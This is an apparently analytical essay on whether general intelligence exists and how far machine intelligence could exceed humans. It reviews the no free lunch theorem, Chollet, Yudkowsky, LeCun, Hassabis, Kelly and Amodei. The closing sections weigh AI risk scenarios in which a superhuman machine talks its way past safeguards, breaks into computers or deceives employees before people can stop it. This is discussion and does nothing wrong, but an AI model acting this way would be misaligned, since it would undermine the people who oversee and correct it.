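David Wolpert and William Macready published the theorem for search problems in 1997. Imagine a finite set of points, each with a hidden value from a finite list. A searcher uncovers the values one at a time and never checks the same point twice. Now take any two methods of searching and any number of checks. Averaged over every possible way of assigning values to points, with each way counting equally, both methods have exactly the same chance of uncovering any given sequence of values. In symbols:

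Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b)

Here f assigns a value to each point, and each sum covers every possible f. The two search methods are a and b, m is the number of checks, and d is the sequence of values found. Any score that depends only on d therefore has the same average for both methods, whether it rewards finding a high value or finding one quickly.

The smallest interesting case has three points in a row, each with the value 0 or 1, so there are eight ways to assign the values. One searcher starts at the left point and the other at the right, and both want to find a 1 on the first try.

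| Values, left to right | Does the left-hand start find a 1? | Does the right-hand start find a 1? | Do the values never decrease? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | No | No | Yes |
| 0, 0, 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 0, 1, 0 | No | No | No |
| 0, 1, 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1, 0, 0 | Yes | No | No |
| 1, 0, 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1, 1, 0 | Yes | No | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each searcher succeeds in four of the eight rows. If the values in this world never decrease from left to right, only four rows remain. The right-hand start succeeds in three of them and the left-hand start in one. In the other four rows, the results are reversed. AISafety.info describes this as paying for lunch, because a method that does better than chance on some problems has to do worse on others.

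The searcher who starts on the right doesn't need to know which of the four non-decreasing rows is the real one. The world only needs to have a pattern that suits the method. Learning depends on patterns too. Suppose a searcher checks the middle point and finds a 1. If all eight rows are possible, the right-hand point is 1 in two of the four remaining rows, so the searcher has learned nothing about it. If the values never decrease, the right-hand point must be 1.

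Chollet summarizes the theorem accurately, but it supports his conclusion only if "general" intelligence means universal intelligence, the ability to beat chance on average across all possible problems, with each counted equally. Broad learning requires only doing well on a wide range of the problems our world presents. The theorem allows this because those problems are not an even sample of all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem a trivial statement about random instances of a problem.

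The no free lunch theorem implies that a specialist does no better on average across all possible problems than a generalist or a method that picks at random. Specialists succeed because the problems they meet have a pattern that suits their methods. If the patterns in biology, engineering and commerce have enough in common, one learner can exploit them all.

There is evidence that real problems do have something in common. In 2023, the machine-learning researcher Micah Goldblum and colleagues argued that they tend to produce data of low complexity, meaning data that a short program could generate. Such data are very rare. Of all possible tables of 0s and 1s of a given size, fewer than one in 500 can be described by a program at least ten bits shorter than the table. Goldblum and colleagues found that neural networks also favour simple patterns, and that networks designed for images could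 compress data from unrelated fields. Even untrained language models tended to produce simple sequences.

This helps explain how one kind of network can be useful for such different work. It doesn't show how much data a network would need to master a new field, or that a single trained network could master every field.

### Yudkowsky's reply on generality

Yudkowsky agreed that no mind does well in every conceivable universe, but argued that some minds are still far more general than others. He illustrated this with methods for predicting the next flip of a possibly biased coin.

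The simplest method always gives heads a 73 per cent chance. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula from probability theory, learns from the flips so far. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next flip this chance of being heads:

(M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

By Laplace's rule, the chance of another head after four heads and no tails is 5/6. The rule ignores the order of the flips, in which a person can notice a pattern. Solomonoff induction, the most general method, covers every pattern that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to the simple ones, as AIXI does with environments. No real computer can run either of them exactly.

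| Method | Coin that lands heads 73% of the time | Coin that lands heads 7% of the time | Heads, tails, tails, repeating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 73% | Correct from the start | Stays at 73% | Stays at 73% |
| Laplace's rule | Close to 73% after a few hundred flips | Close to 7% after a few hundred flips | Settles near 33% |
| A person | Learns roughly how often heads comes up | Learns roughly how often heads comes up | Sees the pattern and predicts almost every flip |
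| Solomonoff induction | Learns the frequency | Learns the frequency | Learns this pattern and far more complicated ones |

Each method copes with a wider range of patterns than the one above it. If the flips turn out to be completely random, the broader methods do only slightly worse than guessing 50 per cent every time. In Yudkowsky's view, this breadth may have a drawback, but only a small one.

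He called the ordering informal, and ranking higher on it does not mean doing better at every task. When people have to guess a coin that lands heads 73 per cent of the time, they often guess heads on about 73 per cent of the flips, a habit psychologists call probability matching. They are right about 61 per cent of the time, while someone who always guesses heads is right 73 per cent of the time. A person can recognise many more patterns than a simple rule can and still do worse at a simple task, as we would expect from Kelly's trade-off.

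Yudkowsky then applied the idea to Chollet's octopus. He agreed that humans are specialised, but argued that the problem we solve is broad enough to let us walk on the Moon, while the octopus's is not. We can do this because the Moon resembles the Earth at a deep level. An electron there has the same charge each time we measure it, so we can still use past experience to predict the future. A human would also fail in a universe without such regularities, but nobody needs a machine to work in one.

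The part of the human brain that controls movement may be too specialised to run an octopus's body. Yudkowsky pointed out that people use the rest of their intelligence to learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes, and he expected them to learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console in the same way. Human children have almost always grown up around other humans, so the human brain never had to evolve the ability to develop alone. Children who grow up in the wild therefore provide little evidence about whether engineers could design a brain with that ability.

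Both replies are good. Chollet's examples show that a mind needs some preparation for its surroundings. Yudkowsky accepts this but asks how much it needs, and whether a machine would take three decades or three days to learn to use a new body. He can't settle these questions by argument, because the answers differ from task to task.

Yudkowsky's preferred evidence was AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with only the rules of Go and played far better than any human after three days of playing against itself. He saw no sharp line between what it learned and the more general problems that humans solve, and no strong reason why a general AI could not surpass our grasp of scientific reasoning in the same way. But every game of Go ends with an exact score, and a computer can play millions of games against itself. A medical researcher may wait years to find out whether a treatment worked. AlphaGo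 Zero therefore shows that machines can quickly overtake human knowledge where they can practice many times in a short period and success is easy to check, and many human jobs lack both conditions.

Yudkowsky also suggested testing any argument against general machine intelligence by asking whether it would rule out humans being far more capable than chimpanzees. Both species depend on their bodies and surroundings, but only humans have built rockets. Chollet's claim that intelligence is situational is therefore true of both species and didn't prevent the gap between them. Yudkowsky told readers who would rather not speak of a gap in intelligence to "call it what you like", because he was concerned about a similar gap in practical capability between people and machines.

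The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who also replied in 2017, agreed with parts of Chollet's essay but not with its title. He accepted that the people who changed history rarely did so by intelligence alone. Chollet considered scientific progress linear, but Barak thought it was accelerating because discoveries give scientists better tools for making further discoveries. He also thought that a simulated population of average people, larger and faster than the real one, would speed up science.

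In Barak's account, progress doesn't need a general mind, because many limited minds with good tools can produce it. He thought words such as "intelligence" and "consciousness" did little to clarify the risk, but he still saw a "nontrivial chance" that people would create a technology that eventually destroys them.

### LeCun and Hassabis

LeCun, a Turing Award winner, objects to the word "general". In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called "artificial general intelligence" a misnomer because human intelligence is "quite specialized". He went further in *EP20* of the podcast The Information Bottleneck, released in December 2025, where he called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS".

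Yann LeCun argues that we seem general to ourselves only because we judge by the problems we can imagine, as Sullivan (2025) reports in *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?*. We never notice failing at the many other problems we can't imagine. Other animals do some things better than we do, and machines beat us at chess. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he says we are weak at chess because we lack the memory to explore enough of the possible sequences of moves.

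According to Sullivan, many people in AI and neuroscience reply that a generalist doesn't have to be the best at everything, especially compared with a calculator. This reply separates how many things a mind can learn from how well it does them. LeCun's chess example is about the second, since it shows that people play far worse than machines. But a human chess champion, unlike a chess program, can also learn to cook, drive and speak Spanish.

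Our blind spots are also more visible than LeCun suggests. People know that they can't find their way by echo as a bat does, or factor a 300-digit number in their heads, and they have built sonar and computers to help. There may well be other problems that nobody can conceive of, and a machine might surpass us at those too. The narrower human minds are, the more machines could do that we cannot, so LeCun's claim that our minds are narrow gives little reassurance to anyone worried about machines.

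Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that, in practice, the no-free-lunch theorem means any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from. But he wrote that brains are "extremely general", and that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described human brains and today's large AI models as approximations of a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation.

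This argument has a problem whichever way we read it. If Hassabis means that a brain could in principle run any program, he is right, but an old home computer with enough extra memory could too, and nobody considers that generally intelligent. If he means that one system could learn every computable pattern from experience, no ordinary program can do this. For any program that always predicts whether the next digit in a sequence will be 0 or 1, we can build a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of the program's prediction. We can compute this sequence by running the program and reversing each prediction, yet the program gets every digit wrong, however much time, memory or data it has.

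Hassabis's other point is better. LeCun had mocked how badly humans play chess, and Hassabis replied that it was amazing that humans had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Evolution didn't select us for the ability to design airliners, but people learned to do it. This is direct evidence of broad learning, and the evidence doesn't depend on Turing machines or unlimited memory.

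LeCun and three co-authors answered in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They say they are not confusing the two ideas, because humans have neither universal intelligence nor the ability to adapt to any computable task. Even if brains are approximate Turing machines, which they don't consider obvious, our time, memory and attention are limited, and we can handle only a "tiny sliver" of possible problems. They think we feel general because we can't see our blind spots.

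With 20 yes-or-no inputs, there are 1,048,576 combinations of answers, and the number of different rules for sorting those combinations into two groups has more than 315,000 digits. No brain could store more than a tiny share of these rules. But nearly all of them have no pattern, so learning one would mean memorizing about a million separate decisions. A person who could learn only the rules with short descriptions would cover almost none of the total but might still cover nearly every rule that anyone has ever had a use for, so the size of the share is a poor guide to its value.

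Goldfeder and colleagues also compare humans with machines on the same task. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is not objectively good at chess, because it is no longer hard to write programs that play much better than he does. This is a reasonable warning against treating the best human as the best possible player. But they also want to show that human adaptation is not general, and the example fails to show this for the same reason as LeCun's. Chess was not important in our evolution, yet people can learn it well enough to enjoy it, teach it and write programs that play it.

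### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI as the goal of AI research with superhuman adaptable intelligence, or SAI. An SAI can adapt to exceed humans "at any task humans can do", and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. The paper's abstract gives a slightly weaker definition, in which an SAI need only exceed humans at the important things they do.

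SAI is a very ambitious form of general intelligence under another name. Hendrycks and colleagues ask an AGI to match or exceed a well-educated adult, while an SAI must be able to exceed people at any task it takes up and learn some tasks that no human can do. If general intelligence means the ability to learn many kinds of task, as it commonly does, an SAI would have more of it than any person. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they are arguing about a word, and reply that words matter a great deal when they define a whole field's aim.

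Once the three meanings are apart, the participants disagree less than their language suggests.

| | Universal intelligence | Broad learning | The human range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly | Denies it | Denies that human minds are general-purpose | Denies that one machine will do everything better than we do |
| Chollet, in 2017 | Denies it | Calls every known mind highly specialised | Expects civilisation to create superhuman AI eventually |
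| Yudkowsky | Does not claim it | Defends it as a matter of degree | Sees no barrier to machines going beyond it |
| Hassabis | Does not claim it | Defends it for brains and large AI models | Uses it to define AGI |
| LeCun and his co-authors | Deny it | Deny that humans have it in general, but propose machines that learn quickly | Want machines that can learn to exceed people at any human task |

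Nobody in the table defends universal intelligence. The largest real disagreement is in the last column, where Kelly denies that the kind of intelligence LeCun and his co-authors want to build is possible.

Much of the capability claim in the risk argument also follows from the definition of SAI. People can do AI research, plan campaigns, persuade one another and break into computers. These tasks are all important, so an SAI could learn to do each better than we can. All four are on Bostrom's list of six superpowers, and only AI research is needed to start Good's intelligence explosion.

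Goldfeder and colleagues present SAI as a target for research and do not predict when anyone will reach it. An SAI must be able to adapt to any part of the human range, but they do not require it to have mastered the whole range at any one time. Their definition does not settle who decides what the system learns, or what goals it pursues. LeCun's own reason for dismissing the danger is about goals, not specialisation. He told the podcast that being intelligent does not make something want to dominate.

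His doubts about large language models are a separate matter too. He thinks that learning from text alone will never produce human-level AI. In December 2025 he was raising money for a company to build world models, which are systems that learn how the world behaves from video and spatial data. If he is right, developers will need a different method, but the resulting machine could be just as capable.

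Goldfeder and colleagues reject several definitions of AGI because nobody could measure progress towards them. They propose measuring an SAI by how quickly it learns new tasks. Speed is easier to measure than general ability, but an overall figure still depends on how much each task counts. They leave others to define which tasks are useful, so their measure is incomplete on the same issue that caused problems for Legg and Hutter's.

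The measure also has to allow for what a system already knows. Otherwise, a system might seem to learn tax law in a day because its training had already included the textbooks. Chollet's 2019 definition, which they call the closest to their own, judges how efficiently a system acquires skills given its prior knowledge and experience.

### Many specialists or one general system

Goldfeder and colleagues expect the best AI systems to be specialists. They argue that the same system should not fold both our proteins and our laundry. Their main example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its large gains in accuracy came from a design and training aimed at that one task.

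They also point to negative transfer, which happens when training a network on one task makes it worse at another. If one task requires a connection to be strong and another requires it to be weak, a shared network can't fully suit both. But they acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure, so the harm from negative transfer varies from case to case.

Many large models reduce the computation they need by sending each query to a different subset of their parameters. Goldfeder and colleagues regard this as an admission that specialisation works, and they allow that a single system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry might match the specialists if it specialised internally. This makes the distinction between one general system and many specialists much less important. A user may be unable to tell whether a question was answered by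 one network, part of a network, or a separate program that the network called. Yudkowsky made the same point to Chollet, writing that it matters little whether we imagine a hundred agents or one, provided that from outside they seem to pursue goals coherently.

The proviso matters because a hundred specialists that work for different owners and never share information would not behave like one agent. Goldfeder and colleagues want people to engineer the coordination rather than assume it. That would give engineers a chance to inspect what passes between specialists, a chance they would not have with a single network.

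Separate specialist systems also have a safety advantage. A program that can only predict protein shapes cannot deceive its operators or break into a bank's computers. A general system that can write software may also be able to find security flaws, whether or not anyone wanted it to.

How long this advantage lasts depends on the speed of adaptation, which Goldfeder and colleagues want to maximise. Suppose a company runs 500 specialists and meets a job that none of them can do. If training another takes a year, people have plenty of time to decide whether they want it to exist. If an adaptable system can produce one in an hour, the company in effect has a single system that can do all 501 jobs, and 500 hours later it could do about a thousand. The specialists would still be separate programs, and each might be useless outside its field, but the group would have few gaps in its abilities,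 and those could soon be filled. The company could then limit what the group does only by controlling what it learns.

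## Limits on intelligence and on what it can achieve

Even a machine that could learn any human job in an hour might do some of those jobs no better than people. People may already be close to the best possible performance, or the work may be held up by something other than thinking. Kelly and Chollet both argue that believers in superintelligence overlook such limits.

### Three claims about the ceiling

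Someone who says that intelligence cannot grow without limit may be denying any of three claims:

- Infinite: ability can rise above any level one cares to name.
- Without a known ceiling: improvement may have to stop somewhere, but nobody has shown where.
- Far above human: the best possible performance is well beyond the best human performance.

Speed shows how these three claims differ. Nothing can travel faster than light, so speed isn't infinite, and we know its limit exactly. That limit is still about 25 million times the top speed of the fastest sprinter. The risk argument depends only on the claim that machines can get far enough above people in intelligence, which could be true even if the other two claims were false.

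In the passages where they define their terms or argue for an explosion, Good, Bostrom and Yudkowsky don't claim that intelligence is infinite. Good wrote "far surpass" and Bostrom "greatly exceeds". Bostrom's equation reaches infinity in one case, but he adds that physical limits would stop the growth first. Chollet described Yudkowsky's view as a prediction that AI would overtake human intelligence "by orders of magnitude in a short time". In his reply on MIRI's site, Yudkowsky agreed that this was more or less what he had meant in 1998. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the predicted lead is very large but finite. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, which criticises his argument, uses the example of a rise from one human's capability to that of human civilisation.

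Yudkowsky came closest to predicting something infinite when he was a teenager, in his 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*. He supposed that once AIs did the research, computing speed would double after two years, then after one year, then after six months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, so the speed would be infinite by then. This was a claim about computers' speed, and he later marked the essay as obsolete.

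Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* quotes the statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". A logarithm has no maximum, but each equal step in intelligence multiplies the resources needed. If a step takes ten times the resources and the first model costs a billion dollars, the model five steps later costs 100 trillion dollars, which is roughly what the world economy produces in a year. Cheaper methods would allow more steps, but the money available would still limit their number. The article also objects that nobody has shown that intelligence comes in equal steps.

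### Kelly's argument from finite quantities

Kelly's fourth heresy is that no dimension of intelligence is infinite. He writes that believers in superhuman AI, especially those who expect it to keep improving itself, rely on an infinite scale for which he finds no evidence. He says temperature, space, time and speed are all finite, so reason is probably finite too. He then asks where the limit is: "Why can't we be at the maximum?"

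Physicists don't know whether space is finite, but Kelly doesn't need that example. A machine with limited matter and energy can do only a limited amount of computing. But the existence of a limit doesn't show how close we are to it, so it doesn't support his suggestion that we may be near it. Temperature is finite too, yet a healthy human body, at about 310 kelvin, is far cooler than the centre of the Sun, at about 15 million.

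Kelly asks whether human intelligence might already be at the maximum, but his own examples count against this. He says that calculators and search engines already exceed people in some abilities, so people can't be at the maximum in those. They might be near it in others, such as judgement, but this needs separate evidence for each ability.

Bostrom gave a reason to doubt that evolution brought humans close to the upper limit of intelligence. He suggested that we are probably the stupidest species capable of starting a technological civilisation, and that we filled this niche because we got there first. A species needs only enough intelligence to begin farming and writing. After that, culture can change the species' way of life much faster than evolution can change its brain.

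Physics also allows computers far more powerful than a brain. Bostrom notes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at two billion cycles a second. Signals travel along nerves at up to 120 metres a second, while light travels 2.5 million times as fast.

Energy sets another limit. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. A machine running on a brain's 20 watts could therefore erase up to about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Lawrence roughly guessed that the brain does a thousand trillion calculations a second. If each calculation erased a thousand bits, the machine could do about 7,000 times as many calculations as the brain on the same power. A data centre can also draw millions of times more power than a brain.

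The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, although reaching that rate would mean turning all of its mass into energy. This is a limit on computing rather than intelligence, since a fast computer can run a useless program. Still, Kelly's premise, applied to hardware, puts the limit far above us.

### Chollet's ball

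Chollet argued in March 2026 that people may be close to a different kind of limit. In tweets quoted in Noah Smith's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* (Noahpinion), he criticised the idea of intelligence as "some kind of unbounded scalar stat, like height", giving talk of a future AI with an IQ of 10,000 as an example. He called intelligence a conversion ratio with an optimal value, and compared raising it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly spherical, any further improvement is small.

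Chollet accepted that clever individuals are not quite at the optimum. He also expected machines to have other advantages, including faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but thought people could mostly get these from external tools.

The ratio comes from Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. A high score at a task isn't enough to show intelligence in this sense, because developers can buy skill by building in knowledge or supplying enormous amounts of training data. The definition compares how far a system has to generalise with what it had to work with. Leaving out several weights and averages, the core of the formula is:

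Intelligence = generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knows at the start, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. As *chollet general intelligence test* explains, if two systems perform equally well, the one with less prior knowledge counts as more intelligent. Suppose two systems master a task with a difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. If the first needs 0.2 units of experience and the second needs 1.1, they score 2 and 0.5 respectively. The first is four times as intelligent by this measure, though both end up with the same skill.

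A guessing game shows why such a ratio can have a best value. Someone picks a number from 1 to 1,024 at random, and a player has to find it by asking yes-or-no questions. A player who asks about each number in turn needs about 512 questions on average, while one who halves the range each time needs ten. No player, however intelligent, can average fewer than ten, because a yes-or-no question rules out, on average, at most half of the remaining numbers.

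But a computer could play a million of these games at once and finish each in a fraction of a second. Real learning also depends on how many cases a learner sees. A surgeon who learns from five operations a week needs about four years to see a thousand. A machine with the same efficiency, learning just as much from each operation, would see a thousand in about a day and a half if it received records of five operations a week from each of a thousand hospitals. It could then pass on what it had learned to every copy of itself.

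Chollet's definition therefore limits intelligence but not skill, which his 2019 paper treats as separate from intelligence. The risk argument is about what machines can do, so it concerns skill. Smith makes a similar reply. He thinks Chollet may be right that individual intelligence has diminishing returns, but points out that companies can add AI workers by building data centres, while the number of human minds depends on the birth rate.

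Chollet's answer about external tools is also incomplete. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell argues that a notebook stores information but doesn't widen working memory. Someone who writes down 500 variables can still consider only about seven of them together, and so will miss a pattern that involves hundreds at once. Towell's example is AlphaFold, a protein program that accounts for interactions among a great many parts of a molecule.

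Chollet could reply that people built AlphaFold and now use it as a tool. But unlike a notebook, AlphaFold computes the answer itself. If people match machines only by handing the work to other machines, they are relying on the abilities that the risk argument is about.

It is also unclear how close human learning is to the best possible. Towell cites average human scores of about 85 per cent on Chollet's first set of ARC puzzles, and says that AI systems score well below this. That comparison is out of date, since AI systems have passed 85 per cent, starting with OpenAI's o3, which scored 87.5 per cent in December 2024. The scores also measure only how many puzzles someone solved, while Chollet's claim is about how little information they needed compared with the best possible learner, which nobody has measured for people.

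### Headroom, task by task

Headroom is the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best possible performance. It varies so much from task to task that a single figure for intelligence in general would be of little use.

| Task | Best human performance | Best possible performance | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | Never loses | Never loses | None |
| Calling a fair coin | Right half the time | Right half the time | None |
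| Chess | Loses to the best programs | Perfect play, which nobody has worked out | Some |
| Scientific research | Major discoveries, often after years of work | Nobody knows the fastest route to a discovery | Unknown |
| Persuasion | Changes some people's minds | Cannot exceed persuading everyone | Unknown |

Chess programs play better than the best human players, so those players still had room to improve. The strongest programs may be close to the limit, because they draw so often that organisers make them start from unbalanced positions. In persuasion, the obvious limit, convincing everyone, is too high to be informative. If a good campaigner wins over 5 people in 100, perhaps no argument would move 90 of the other 95.

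Smith thinks people may be near the maximum at some everyday tasks. He writes that the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics, but would sound like a fairly smart ordinary person when discussing where to have lunch. An AI may never recommend lunch much better than a thoughtful human does. This is plausible, since a diner can enjoy a meal only so much, but nobody has much to gain from superhuman ability at this task.

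The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Smith also quotes, predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events, because much of the error comes from chance and no forecaster can remove it.

Suppose that, given everything anyone could know beforehand, the favourite in each of many elections has an 80 per cent chance of winning. A perfect forecaster says 80 per cent each time and a decent one says 70 per cent. Both name the right winner in 80 per cent of elections. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the forecast and the result, is 0.16 for the perfect forecaster and 0.17 for the decent one (lower is better). Always saying 50 per cent scores 0.25, so the decent forecaster has made 0.08 of the possible 0.09 improvement.

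This ceiling depends on what information the forecasters have. A machine that could read millions of private messages would have information that no pollster has, so its best possible score would be better. Small advantages also add up over many decisions. Someone with a 50 per cent chance of winning each even-money bet has about an even chance of being ahead after a thousand bets, while someone with a 55 per cent chance will be ahead about 99.9 per cent of the time.

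### Why better measurements add so little to some forecasts

In a chaotic system, tiny errors grow until the forecast is useless. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, and a machine measures the atmosphere a million times more precisely than we do. A million is about 2²⁰, so the machine's error takes about 20 doublings, or 40 days, to become as large as ours was at the start. The machine can therefore forecast about 40 days further ahead than we can.

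| Measurements more precise by a factor of | Extra days of forecast |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 20 |
| 1 million | 40 |
| 1 billion | 60 |

Each extra thousandfold gain in precision adds the same 20 days. A more intelligent forecaster couldn't overcome this by reasoning better about the measurements, because they don't contain the missing information. The real atmosphere is probably harder to predict than the example, since errors in its smallest movements grow faster than errors in large weather systems.

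*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, published by the research group AI Impacts in 2023, uses chaos to argue that even unlimited cognitive ability would not bring unlimited skill at predicting the world. In a companion piece, Jeffrey Heninger gives the example of a pinball bouncing between round pins. The uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce, so after 12 bounces an error the width of an atom has become as wide as a pin. Nobody can measure the ball's position more precisely than an atom's width, so nobody can predict its path much beyond 12 bounces.

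This argument refutes the idea of a machine that foresees everything, but it is less effective against one that can keep observing and correcting. A pinball player can't predict a dozen bounces but can still use the flippers when the ball comes down. *The AI Folks Don’t Seem to Understand Intelligence*, a News India Times column by Gautam Mukunda of the Yale School of Management, gives the example of the Wright brothers. As bicycle makers, they knew that a rider keeps an unstable machine upright through constant corrections, and they applied this to aeroplanes. Their better-funded rival Samuel Langley designed an aeroplane to be stable without such corrections, and it fell into the Potomac.

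### Thought and experiment

Kelly's fifth heresy is that intelligence is only one factor in progress. He coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of thinking power holds progress back. His main example is medicine. He argues that nobody, however clever, could work out how the human body ages just by reading the existing literature, because it doesn't contain enough of the right data. Researchers have to do experiments, many of which give contradictory results and lead to more experiments. They also have to wait for cells to grow, so the work takes days, months or years. He writes that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

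Kelly thinks simulations only partly solve this problem. He argues that a simulation can run faster than the real thing only if it leaves something out, and researchers have to check in real time whether what they left out mattered. He applies the same reasoning to Good's intelligence explosion, arguing that inventing a better mind takes data and trial and error as well as hard thinking about intelligence.

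Kelly is right that a superintelligence could not cure cancer in an afternoon. But a model can often leave things out and still predict accurately. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead while ignoring nearly every fact about the Sun, the Earth and the Moon. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures determined by experiment, and it can now predict the shapes of proteins that no laboratory has examined. The experiments took decades and were necessary, as Kelly would expect, but they spared researchers many later ones. AI research also has an advantage over research on ageing because its experiments run on computers. They cost money and can take months, but researchers don't have to wait for patients to grow old.

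Mukunda supports Kelly's side with the history of the atomic bomb. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein, Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, accounted for only 4 per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost of almost $2 billion. Eighty per cent went to the plants that made uranium and plutonium. These figures show that the project needed much more than thinking, though they don't measure how much the thinking mattered. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that the bomb could not have been built without scientists, or by scientists alone.

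Mukunda adds that AI is most useful where feedback is fast and clear, which cancer research lacks because living systems can take years to respond. He writes that intelligence may improve the "hit rate" of experiments but can't avoid that delay.

A higher success rate can still save a lot of time, even if no trial gets shorter. Suppose a laboratory tests one drug at a time, each trial takes eight years, and one drug in ten works. Finding a drug that works takes ten trials on average, or 80 years. If better thinking raises the success rate to one in two, it takes two trials on average, or 16 years. Perfect choices would cut the wait to eight years, the length of one trial, so intelligence can speed up discovery tenfold at most in this example.

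### Amodei's bottlenecks

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, accepts much of Kelly's argument and still expects enormous progress. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he borrows an idea from economics to ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much extra intelligence helps with a task when everything else stays the same. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots doesn't help much once it runs out of planes. Similarly, extra intelligence may achieve little once a laboratory runs out of data or has to wait for an experiment.

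Amodei lists several bottlenecks that limit what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, missing data, chaotic systems, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. As Mukunda notes, he gives the same example as Kelly, particle physics, where researchers have plenty of theories but lack the accelerator data to choose between them.

He nevertheless predicts that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years, and thinks it could reduce cancer deaths by 95 per cent or more. He argues that much of biology's progress comes from a small number of discoveries, often of new tools for measuring or editing living things, and that a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. He also expects intelligence to get around some bottlenecks over time, for example by designing experiments that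 produce results sooner. He doesn't predict a hundredfold acceleration, because some experiments have to be done in sequence and some delays can't be removed.

Kelly also says that AI will speed up discovery significantly, but he gives no figure. He and Amodei therefore disagree mainly about how much, which depends on how many slow experiments better ideas could replace or avoid. Amodei supports his tenfold figure with a judgement about the history of biology rather than a measurement, and he runs a company that sells AI, so Mukunda has reason to be sceptical of the figure. But Amodei already accounts for bottlenecks, so their existence doesn't refute his forecast.

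### What the results of 2026 show

Smith reports that in 2026 an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about polynomials that had been open for 87 years. Later that year, OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. This is the company's own claim, and mathematicians usually need a long time to check such an important proof.

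If these results hold up, they are evidence against Kelly's suggestion that humans may be at the maximum, at least in mathematics. They also fit his argument about thinkism, because a mathematician can test an idea without growing a cell or building a collider. Amodei would expect the same pattern. The five to ten years he predicts begin only once powerful AI exists, so it is too early for a lack of cures to count against his prediction.

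Smith is struck by how little has changed outside mathematics and software. Productivity growth in the United States has been decent but not amazing, and AI hasn't greatly disrupted employment. This supports those who stress bottlenecks, but it doesn't show whether the bottlenecks are permanent or companies and laboratories are just slow to adopt new tools.

Mukunda also cites evidence that research gets harder as a field advances. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This is the rising recalcitrance in Bostrom's equation. But density kept doubling because the industry hired more people. If machines could do research, a field could add researchers much faster than universities can train people, as long as there were enough chips and electricity.

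Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought modelled automated AI research on the assumption that progress gets harder as software approaches its limits. They still found a roughly 60 per cent chance that full automation would compress three years of AI progress into one. The result depends on the model's assumptions, but it shows that a forecast can include both a ceiling and a period of rapid growth.

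### Which limits weaken the risk argument

The finite supply of matter and energy rules out only infinite intelligence. An optimal value for Chollet's ratio also does little to weaken the risk argument, since a machine at that value could still outdo people by being faster, having more data and running in greater numbers. To weaken the argument, a limit has to keep machines near the human level at work that matters, or slow them down enough for people to respond.

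Low headroom, meaning little room to improve on human ability, would limit a machine's advantage over people. If the best possible persuader were only slightly better than a good human one, a machine could not talk its way past every safeguard. But headroom would have to be low for many other abilities too, because a machine held to the human level at persuasion might still be far better at finding flaws in software. Chaos gives less protection in a contest, because it limits both sides. A general who can foresee the weather for only 12 days still has an advantage over one who can foresee it for ten.

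The need for experiments mainly limits how fast a machine can act. A machine whose plan required new factories or untested materials would have to build and test them, which takes time and might expose the plan. Breaking into a computer or deceiving an employee would take much less time, because the computer and the employee already exist. When a plan depends on slow physical work, the delay helps people only if they can find out what the machine is doing and can still stop it.

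## How defenders of the risk argument answered

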